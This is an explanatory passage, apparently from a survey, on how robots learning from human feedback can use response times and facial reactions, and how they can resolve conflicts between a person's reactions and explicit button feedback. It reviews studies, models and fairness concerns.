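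The 5% error rate is optimistic, since the 2024 detector misclassified more than a quarter of answers. Real people can also be wrong without feeling any doubt. Scherf, Turan and Koert had 28 people advise a robot that was sorting objects by weight. In one experiment, the colours of the objects and boxes misleadingly suggested sorting by colour, and people did not find out whether an object had gone into the right box. They often chose the wrong box, yet their median response time for these choices was 1.60 seconds, compared with 1.81 seconds for the easy advice about reaching and grasping. A robot that gave quicker answers more weight would have favoured the bad advice.

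Response time was more useful when people knew that weight mattered and could see what the objects contained. They took a median of 2.56 seconds to choose a box for unfamiliar objects and 1.17 for familiar ones. Facial movement differed little between the two, and the researchers excluded seven bearded participants from that analysis because the software measured their faces poorly.

How the program combined the two cues also affected the result. Averaging them gave a median certainty of 0.90 for unfamiliar objects and 1.0 for familiar ones, so a typical hesitation would barely have changed what the robot did. Multiplying them as probabilities often rated uncertain advice as completely certain. The program gave most faces a certainty of 1, which leaves no probability of doubt, so even a very long pause could not change the product.

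Neither study shows a robot learning better because it detected a real person's doubt. The 2024 study leaves weighting feedback to future work. In the 2022 study, the behavioural cues that improved learning were simulated, and the learning test with real advice used only consistency and past rewards. In the last experiment, the robot could reject people's advice as they gave it, but the paper doesn't state whether their hesitation affected what it rejected.

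### Why close decisions take longer

Response time was the most informative cue in both studies, and psychologists have a mathematical account of why. The drift-diffusion model assumes that someone comparing two options gathers noisy evidence until they have enough to decide. The evidence starts at 0, and after time t it is

E(t) = v·t + B(t)

The drift v is how much more the person values option 1 than option 2, and it is negative if they prefer option 2. B(t) is random noise with variance t. The person chooses option 1 when the evidence reaches a boundary at +a and option 2 when it reaches −a. A more cautious person has a larger a.

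The probability p of choosing option 1 follows from the fact that the average of exp(−2vE) stays constant, because the drift lowers it exactly as fast as the noise raises it. It starts at 1, since E starts at 0. When the person decides, E is either +a or −a, so

p·exp(−2av) + (1 − p)·exp(2av) = 1

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

This is the same choice formula as in the earlier methods, with 2a as the rationality parameter. If option 1 counts as +1 and option 2 as −1, the mean choice is p − (1 − p), which equals tanh(av).

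The mean decision time follows from the average evidence at the end. Since that evidence is +a or −a, its average is a·tanh(av). Evidence also grows by v per unit of time on average, so its final average must equal v times the mean time. Therefore

mean time = (a/v)·tanh(av)

mean choice / mean time = v/a

The table shows what this implies when a = 1.

| Drift v | Chooses option 1 | Mean decision time |
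|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 59.9% | 0.99 |
| 0.3 | 64.6% | 0.97 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 |

The person nearly always picks option 1 whether the drift is 2 or 3, so choices hardly distinguish the two, but response times differ by almost a third. Individual times vary a lot, though, so the robot would need about 25 answers to each question before the gap in mean times reached two standard errors, compared with more than 300 using choices alone. For the weak preferences in the first two rows, the times are almost the same and choices are the better guide.

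A drift of −2 produces the same response times as a drift of 2, so response time can't show which option someone prefers. This makes it a natural confidence weight. But in the model, when someone faces the same question repeatedly, their slow answers are as likely to match their preference as their fast ones. Slow answers are less reliable overall only because close decisions produce more of them.

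Comparing people by speed can be misleading. With v = 1, someone with a = 1 takes 0.76 on average and chooses the option they prefer 88% of the time. Someone with a = 2 takes 1.93 and chooses it 98% of the time. The slower person is more careful, so their answers deserve more weight.

### Adding time to choices

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, based a learning method on the ratio v/a. For each question, the program adds up the person's choices, coded as +1 and −1, and divides by their total decision time. If someone chooses pepperoni first in all ten answers, the estimate is 2 when the answers take 5 seconds in total and 0.5 when they take 20. The program then uses linear regression across all the questions to estimate how much each feature of the options matters to the person.

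The researchers used three existing datasets:

| Task | People | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two gambles, each with two possible foods | 42 | 60 to 200 each |
| Accepting or refusing a snack in place of a fixed one | 31 | 17 snacks, ten times each |
| Choosing between two snacks | 39 | 49 to 100 each |

The researchers fitted a drift-diffusion model to each person's answers and used it to simulate new choices and response times. The program had to find the person's favourite option within a fixed total response time. In all three datasets, it made fewer errors when it used both choices and response times than when it used choices alone. But the simulated people followed the model that the method assumes and were never distracted, so the results show how useful response times would be if the model were right.

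People also need time to take in the question and make their response. In the fitted models, this time ranged from 0.14 to 1.92 seconds, depending on the person and the task. The method is meant to subtract it from the total response time, but the program found the favourite option about as reliably without the subtraction.

### Guarding against errors in the timing model

The 2024 method works best when people answer the same question repeatedly. A robot will often ask each question only once, so it has to predict the mean response time for that question from the person's answers to other questions. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, developed a method that is less sensitive to errors in this prediction.

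Let Y be the choice, T the observed decision time and t the predicted mean time, with a = 1. A simple method would look for the strength of preference r that minimises the average of

(Y − r·t)²

The new method starts with a rough estimate r₀, for example from choices alone, and minimises the average of

(Y − (T − t)·r₀ − r·t)²

Suppose the true strength is 2, so the mean choice is 0.964 and the mean time is 0.482, but the program predicts a time of 0.40. The simple method estimates 0.964/0.40 = 2.41. The new method corrects for the observed times being 0.082 longer than predicted on average. If r₀ is 1.6, it subtracts 0.082 × 1.6 from the mean choice before dividing by 0.40, which gives 2.08. The remaining error is small because it depends on the product of the errors in the predicted time and r₀, so it would be zero if either were exactly right.

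Sawarni and colleagues tested the method with simulated choices and response times. In one experiment, the program learned from 2,000 pairs of options, with boundaries from 0.5 to 2.5. Regret is the reward lost when the program picks the wrong option from new pairs.

| Method | Squared error, a = 0.5 | Squared error, a = 2.5 | Regret, a = 0.5 | Regret, a = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 13.1 | 20.2 | 0.298 | 0.376 |
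| Simple method with times | 10.3 | 13.2 | 0.254 | 0.317 |
| New method with times | 9.3 | 10.1 | 0.254 | 0.309 |

Adding response times reduced both measures. The new method estimated strengths more accurately than the simple one, but it was hardly better at picking the right option. It also had the lowest error in a test with image pairs from a real dataset, though the choices and response times were again simulated.

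The paper also states that the method is robust to a wrong assumption about reading and pressing time, but its formula doesn't seem to support this. If people need 0.2 seconds more than the program assumes, the observed and predicted times are both too long by 0.2 seconds, so the difference T − t averages zero and doesn't correct the estimate. The estimate becomes 0.964/0.682 = 1.41 instead of 2. The error lowers the estimates of strong preferences without changing their order, which may be why Li, Zhang and colleagues found that ignoring reading and pressing time did little harm when they only needed to identify the favourite option.

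The method assumes that everyone shares one reward function, apart from differences captured in the data about each question. It therefore does little to account for some people being slower than others.

### Ranking each person's answers by speed

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) accounts for differences between people by comparing each answer only with others from the same person. It ranks a person's answers from fastest to slowest and treats faster answers as signs of stronger preferences. It uses only the order, so it doesn't matter whether the slowest answer took four seconds or forty.

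The program then looks for a reward function that explains both the choices and the ranking. For each answer, let s be the reward of the chosen option minus that of the rejected one. The program adds an artificial entry with s = 0 at the bottom of the list and calculates the probability of the whole ranking by filling one place at a time. At each step, an entry's probability of coming next is

exp(s) / Σ exp(s′)

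where the sum runs over all the entries not yet placed. Suppose someone answers one question quickly and another slowly. A reward function with differences of 1.5 for the quick answer and 0.5 for the slow one gives the ranking a probability of 0.63 × 0.62 = 0.39. With the differences swapped, the probability is only 0.19. Both reward functions predict the two choices correctly, so without the times the program would have no reason to prefer either. The artificial entry keeps the time from reversing an answer, because even the slowest answer ranks above zero.

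Kaufmann and colleagues first tested this with 50 simulated answers from five imaginary people who worked at very different speeds. The table shows the percentage of new choices the program predicted correctly, averaged over 100 datasets.

| Simulated answers | Choices only | Ranked within each person | Ranked across everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No random errors | 77.7 | 82.1 | 73.3 |
| Random errors in choices and times | 76.9 | 80.8 | 71.0 |
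| Drift-diffusion model | 76.3 | 77.7 | 69.9 |

Ranking each person's answers separately by response time let the program match the results from choices alone with 61% to 83% as much data. The gain was smallest with the drift-diffusion model, which has the most support from psychology. Ranking everyone's answers together was worse than ignoring the times. The simulation probably exaggerates this problem, because some of the simulated people could easily be ten times slower than others.

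The method did not help the program learn when it used real response times, even when the researchers grouped the answers by worker and by text length. The times came from MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared pairs of written responses. The researchers suggest that the times were uninformative because workers also had to rate and explain their choices. Ranking comparisons by how much four workers agreed did work, and raised the score on a separate benchmark by three percentage points. The ranking method can therefore be useful with a better signal than these response times.

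Of the three response-time studies, this is the only one that trained a program on people's actual times. All three tested response times only on choices between options such as snacks, images or texts, not on feedback to a robot. Kaufmann and colleagues also tried their ranking method on simulated robots, but ranked those comparisons by simulated task rewards instead of response times. Someone judging a robot's movement has to watch it first, so a late button press may only mean they waited for the arm to stop.

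### Slow for other reasons

People can also answer slowly because they are distracted, find the question hard to read or have difficulty moving, and these delays affect the methods differently. Suppose someone answers the same question ten times in half a second each, except that a phone call adds ten seconds to one answer. If the program divides choices by total time, its estimate falls from 2 to 0.67. If it ranks the answers by speed, only the interrupted one moves to the bottom. Li, Zhang and colleagues suggest using eye tracking to find answers given without attention. For one of their datasets, they removed times below 200 milliseconds or more than five standard deviations above the mean. Very fast answers can be as misleading as slow ones, since someone who presses buttons at random to finish early will look confident.

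A robot that treats slow responses as weak preferences can be unfair to people who have difficulty moving. Suppose two people share a kitchen robot, have equally strong but opposite preferences, and both decide in half a second. One takes another 0.3 seconds to press the button, and the other, who has arthritis, takes 1.5. A robot that divides each choice by total response time estimates preference strengths of 1.25 and 0.5. If it adds up their preferences to decide for the household, it decides against the person with arthritis. Li, Zhang and colleagues also warn of bias against people who respond slowly.

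Ranking each person's answers separately removes the effect of a delay that is the same every time, but not one that depends on the answer. If the "bad job" button is harder to reach than the "good job" button, criticism will arrive later, so the robot will give it less weight and overestimate the person's satisfaction. Long questions cause a similar problem because the robot may treat reading time as doubt about whatever takes longest to describe.

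A robot could estimate the delay by asking the person to press each button as soon as a light comes on, then subtract that time from later answers. This would correct for stiff hands and distant buttons, but not for reading time or distractions such as a ringing phone.

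## When a reaction contradicts the explicit feedback

Suppose the robot drops a jar of olives, and the person laughs and then presses "bad job". If the decoder classifies laughter as approval, the robot has a channel conflict, meaning that implicit and explicit feedback point to opposite judgements of the same behaviour. The robot can calculate a compromise between the two, as in the earlier example of a frown and a "good job" press, but whether it should depends on why they disagree.

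### Smiling when the robot fails

People often smile and laugh when a robot fails. In *Systematic analysis of video data from different human–robot interaction studies*, Giuliani, Mirnig and colleagues (2015) counted 314 smiles and 98 laughs in 578 error situations. People smiled more at technical failures, such as a robot losing its grip on an object (0.69 smiles per situation), than when a robot broke a social rule, for example by asking for the same directions again (0.46). But the researchers only used videos that contained errors, so these counts don't show whether people smile more at failures than at successes.

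Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or 'Noise'*, also recorded what people did when nothing had gone wrong. They left a coffee-making robot in a university hallway for about three weeks, and 49 people used it and experienced 43 errors. People smiled at 60% of the errors, but in 62% of the interactions they also smiled at other times. Smiles can still help identify errors, because they were probably concentrated around them. The first reaction to an error lasted about nine seconds on average, while a whole interaction lasted more than five minutes. Grimaces followed 21% of the errors and were easier to interpret, because they never occurred at other times. In *Human strategies for correcting 'human-robot' errors during a laundry sorting task* (2025), people also laughed more when a helper called Laundrobot made errors.

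Some of these smiles may express frustration. Weidemann and Rußwinkel (2021), in *The Role of Frustration in Human–Robot Interaction*, had 30 people hand coloured balls to two robots. The researchers made each robot fail in nine of its 11 handovers for one group and in two for the other. The group with more errors rated its frustration about 32 points higher on a 100-point scale, and more of its members smiled and laughed after errors. But the researchers only recorded whether each person smiled at least once. If each error had a 20% chance of producing a smile, 36% of people would smile at least once over two errors and 87% over nine. The difference in smiling may therefore come from the number of errors alone.

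Better evidence comes from *Exploring Temporal Patterns in Classifying Frustrated and Delighted Smiles* (Picard, McDuff and Hoque), which compared acted expressions with natural ones. When people acted out frustration, 90% did not smile, but 90% did smile when a task really frustrated them. A decoder trained on acted expressions would probably classify many frustrated smiles as approval.

Laughter is easier to use when the robot's goal is to make people laugh. In *How to Shape the Humor of a Robot*, Weber, Ritschel and colleagues (2018) built a robot that learned which kinds of jokes, grimaces and sounds a person found funny. Its only reward was the average of a smile score and a laughter score, measured from the punchline onwards. Each of 24 people had one session with this robot and one with a version that chose at random. Over both sessions, the two versions' amusement scores differed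 by only about one percentage point. In the first session alone, the learning robot did better (p = 0.02), but Weber and colleagues made that comparison only after seeing that session order mattered.

Even here, people's laughter didn't always match their opinions. On some questions they rated the random robot as funnier, perhaps because it offered more variety. Some people also reacted when the robot wasn't measuring laughter, for example because they took a while to understand a joke, so the joke received less reward than it could have.

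### A frown followed by "affirmative"

In *Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes*, Hayes, Moosaei and Riek (2016) recorded people's reactions and their explicit verdicts in the same session. Eleven people taught a small humanoid robot the Hokey Pokey, one limb at a time. After each limb, the robot performed what it had learned so far and asked whether it had danced correctly, and the person answered "affirmative" or "negative". The robot made one planned mistake, either adding three moves or stopping after one, and there were also some unplanned ones. Participants thought the study was about how well people can teach robots. Two coders later counted their reactions on video.

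| Reactions per limb | Robot correct | Robot incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Smile | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Nod | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Frown | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| Scrunched eyebrows | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| Head shake | 0.01 | 0.21 |

Hayes and colleagues associate smiles and nods with correct dancing, but in their figures both were about twice as common when the robot danced incorrectly. By these averages, a smile was nearly as good a sign of a mistake as a frown, and a head shake was a much better sign than either. With only 11 participants, though, one or two people could account for much of the pattern.

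Most answers matched the reactions before them, but one participant frowned for a few seconds, sighed, closed their eyes, glanced away and frowned again before answering "affirmative". The paper doesn't state whether the robot had danced correctly. If it had, the participant may have been bored. Another participant described losing focus while the robot repeated parts it already knew. If it hadn't, the participant may have wanted to finish the session sooner, because answering "negative" meant teaching the same limb again. The robot should trust the answer if the dance was correct and the frown if it wasn't.

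### Four causes of conflict

Suppose the robot passes the cheese, the person presses "good job" and the decoder outputs "bad". At least four different things could have happened.

| Cause | Example | Better guide to what the person thinks of getting the cheese |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding error | The person squinted, and the decoder classified it as a frown | Button |
| Reaction to something else | The person frowned at a message on their phone | Button |
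| Polite or mistaken press | The person wanted the pepperoni but praised the robot anyway | Reaction |
| Different judgements | The cheese was right, but the robot banged the container down | Button, though the frown is also correct |

A better decoder would prevent the first kind of conflict but not the second, because the person really did frown, but at the phone. In the coffee study, people smiled and talked in response to the robot, their companions, passers-by and their phones. They used their phones in 38% of the interactions, not counting those who filmed the robot. Groups also said about 4.2 sentences a minute that were unrelated to the robot or the coffee, compared with 0.1 for people on their own. Some people also reacted when an earlier error did not recur, so a surprised face could follow a success.

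Button presses made out of politeness are harder to detect, but some people do seem to hold back criticism. One participant in *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* felt uncomfortable telling the robot it had done something wrong. Another had not planned to report an error because they doubted the robot could fix it.

Politeness makes praise less reliable than criticism. Suppose someone presses "good job" after 95% of the actions they like and 30% of those they dislike, and "bad job" after the rest. Praise is only 3.2 times as likely after an action they like as after one they dislike, while criticism is 14 times as likely after an action they dislike as after one they like. If this person presses "good job" and frowns, the probability that they approve is 0.63, instead of the 0.83 in the earlier example. The robot should therefore estimate a separate reliability for each button.

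### Judging different things

When the person likes the cheese but not the noise, both signals are correct. They conflict because the robot treats them as judgments of the same thing. *Working with troubles and failures in conversation between humans and robots* (2023) describes an experiment in which people liked a deliberately faulty robot better than a flawless one. Someone who smiles at such a robot may sincerely like it, even if they would rate its performance as poor.

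*Self-Annotation Methods for Aligning Implicit and Explicit Human Feedback in Human-Robot Interaction* (Zhang, Narcomey and colleagues, 2023) describes the study that produced the robot photographer recordings in REACT. The 40 participants watched videos of their own sessions and separately rated each robot action from 1 to 7 for photographic proficiency, social appropriateness and entertainment. A joke might entertain someone without helping to take the photo, so a laugh and a low proficiency rating could both be accurate.

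The researchers trained a separate neural network to predict each of the three ratings from measurements of the person's face, gaze and head, along with the type of action the robot had just taken. They tested each network on people who were left out of its training data and compared it with always guessing the average rating.

| Rating | Did the network predict it better than the average rating did? |
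|---|---|
| Proficiency | Yes, with a mean error of 1.16 points |
| Social appropriateness | No significant improvement |
| Entertainment | No significant improvement |

It is perhaps surprising that faces didn't help more with entertainment, since people tend to laugh when something entertains them. Even for proficiency, faces may have contributed little to the result. The network's input included the type of action the robot had taken, and one type was turning the camera away from the person, which is plainly bad photography. Zhang and colleagues did not test a network that received only the type of action, so we can't tell from their results how much the faces added.

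A robot that learns from both signals should find out what a reaction is about before weighing it against a button press. A designer could keep separate reward functions for choosing the right ingredient and for handling it gently, but that only helps if the robot can tell which of the two a frown refers to.

### When faces reveal almost nothing

A reaction can correct a misleading button press only if it contains usable information, and sometimes it contains very little. For *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* (2025), Janssens, De Bock and colleagues recorded 240 conversations in which a robot explained recipes to 40 people. They planted four kinds of mistakes in the robot's script: interruptions, irrelevant comments, too much information and too little. After replying to each thing the robot said, people pressed a button to report whether it had been a mistake. They marked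 27% of the about 2,600 short exchanges as mistakes.

The researchers then trained models to predict the button presses from video. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen mistake a higher score than a randomly chosen exchange without one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and the best model reached 0.48. To check the method, they also trained a model on 139 short internet clips of people who looked either clearly confused or neutral. That model reached 0.78, so the method could detect obvious expressions.

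People did little better than the models. Seventeen observers watched 20 of the exchanges without sound and classified 56% correctly, although always answering "no mistake" would have been right for 70%. The observers agreed with one another no more than expected by chance.

| | Observers who answered "mistake" | Observers who answered "no mistake" |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges with a mistake | 50% | 50% |
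| Exchanges without a mistake | 41% | 59% |

Observers were therefore only 1.2 times as likely to answer "mistake" when the person had reported one as when the person hadn't. That gives a reaction a log-odds weight of 0.20, compared with 2.20 for the button in the earlier example, so it would take 11 independent reactions of this kind to cancel one press. A robot in this setting should give faces almost no weight, and it shouldn't treat a neutral face as approval.

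The coffee study, where people reacted to 42 of the 43 errors, seems to contradict these results, but its coders knew when an error had happened and looked for a reaction to it. Janssens and colleagues' observers had to infer errors from people's faces, as a robot must if it doesn't know it has made a mistake. Spilled coffee may also provoke stronger reactions than an irrelevant remark about a recipe.

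The estimate for the models is imprecise because the test data came from only about four people. Janssens and colleagues also ask whether having the button discouraged people from showing their reactions. If it did, the two signals would partly replace each other, and researchers would have to measure a decoder's reliability in sessions where people also had the button.

### Choosing a response

The simplest way to resolve a conflict is to follow the explicit feedback. The system in *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* does this in part, because it accepts a spoken error report at once but asks the person about a reaction that suggests an error. A version that relied only on spoken reports still detected every error in the assembly task and 92% in the packing task, though it took about two seconds longer on average than the full system. Ignoring faces therefore affected speed more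 than accuracy, at least with errors as obvious as a missed grasp. The drawback of always following explicit feedback is that the robot can't use a person's reactions to correct for praise given out of politeness.

Weighting the signals by their reliability lets a strong reaction count against doubtful praise. PIE, the pizza-making system, weights task actions this way instead of facial reactions, but it needs calibration because wrong weights increase its error. Weighting also treats every disagreement as noise. If someone praises the cheese but frowns at the robot for banging the container, the robot slightly lowers its confidence about the cheese and keeps banging the container.

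Context can help identify what caused a reaction. The system in *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* ignores reactions that begin more than three seconds after the robot stops moving. This filters out some irrelevant expressions, but the study didn't compare the system with and without the rule. In the coffee study, reactions began an average of 19 seconds after people could first have noticed the error, with wide variation, so a three-second limit could miss many of them. People also reacted to the delayed consequences of errors. After the robot dropped a coffee capsule, they reacted again when it went on to serve hot water.

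Stiber and colleagues suggest using gaze to find out what someone is reacting to, and giving more weight to a reaction that several people share. Neither idea has been tested yet. People in a group also set off each other's reactions, so three friends laughing together may be closer to one piece of evidence than to three, just as successive frames of one frown are. Watching the whole scene also means filming bystanders.

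The fourth option is for the robot to ask the person. Candon (2023), in *Towards Creating Better Interactive Agents*, proposed using reactions to decide when to request explicit feedback. After an apparently negative reaction, the robot could check that its last action was unwanted, ask what it should have done instead, or ask why the action was wrong. It could also ask after trying several actions without any change in the person's behaviour. Candon did not test the proposal.

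*Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* provides the best evidence for having the robot ask whether something is wrong. The robot detected 38.5% of the errors in the assembly task and 53.8% in the packing task from people's reactions. In the assembly task, people were more satisfied with how this robot handled errors than with how the robot that relied only on their reports did (medians of 6.25 and 5 out of 7, p = 0.011), and some liked being asked even when nothing was wrong. If the person said there was no problem, the robot temporarily required stronger evidence from their face before asking again.

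But the study doesn't report how many questions were unnecessary, and each one paused the robot. Fourteen people used this version for one session, so they had little time to grow tired of it. Someone too polite to press "bad job" may also say that everything is fine when the robot asks. A question such as "Cheese or pepperoni first next time?" might work better, because the person can answer it without criticising the robot.

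Asking the person a question can be more useful when they react without giving explicit feedback than when their reaction contradicts their feedback. In the earlier example, a robot that assumes approval when the person presses "good job" and frowns is wrong 17% of the time. If the person frowns and presses nothing, the robot's best guess is disapproval, which is wrong 35% of the time. A truthful answer would therefore prevent about twice as many errors after the silent frown. With the polite person described above, the robot would be wrong 37% of the time after praise and a frown, so asking about that conflict would be worthwhile.

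### Expressive people

The people in the 2016 dance study averaged 32 visible reactions each, but one showed 77.5 and three showed about 12 or fewer, even when they noticed mistakes. If a robot gives every reaction the same weight, the most expressive person will influence it most.

Suppose two people share a kitchen. One wants the cheese first and shows six readable reactions in an evening, and the other wants the pepperoni first and shows one. If the robot treats all seven reactions as evidence about a single household preference, with each reaction worth 0.62 in log-odds, it calculates a 96% probability that cheese should come first. The less expressive person would have to press the button twice to reverse this. A robot that asks questions in response to reactions would make the imbalance worse, because it would also collect more explicit feedback from the more expressive person.

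One remedy is to estimate each person's preference separately and then weight the two estimates equally. The robot also has to calibrate how it interprets each person's facial expressions. Suppose the decoder gives each reaction a score that averages +d when the person approves and −d when they disapprove. If the scores are normally distributed around these averages with standard deviation σ, a score has the correct sign with probability Φ(d/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

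| Person | d | σ | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressive | 2 | 2 | 84% |
| Reserved | 0.5 | 0.5 | 84% |
| Almost expressionless | 0.05 | 0.5 | 54% |

The first two people's faces are equally informative, but a robot that uses the raw scores gives the expressive person four times as much influence. Dividing each score by that person's σ corrects this. It doesn't help with the third person, because it enlarges the random variation as much as the signal. The robot can learn from that person only through buttons, questions or their actions, so treating them fairly may mean asking them to do more of the teaching.

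Calibration can also correct for a habitual frown, or for a smile that usually accompanies mistakes, if the robot compares the person's reactions with their explicit feedback. Collecting that feedback takes time. In the photographer study, people needed nearly five minutes to rate 12 robot actions on the three scales when they rated action by action, and seven minutes when they rated one scale at a time. Zhang and colleagues expect adapting the model to each person to improve its predictions, but they left this to future work. The pizza study's calibration covered only buttons and task actions.

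A calibration can also go out of date. Candon and colleagues found with REACT that people's faces became less expressive during a session. In Giuliani and colleagues' videos, people smiled 0.71 times per error situation in groups, compared with 0.37 times alone, and laughed six times as often in groups. The groups and the individuals were often doing different tasks, which may explain part of the gap. Still, a robot calibrated while someone cooks alone may read too much into their laughter when friends come to dinner.
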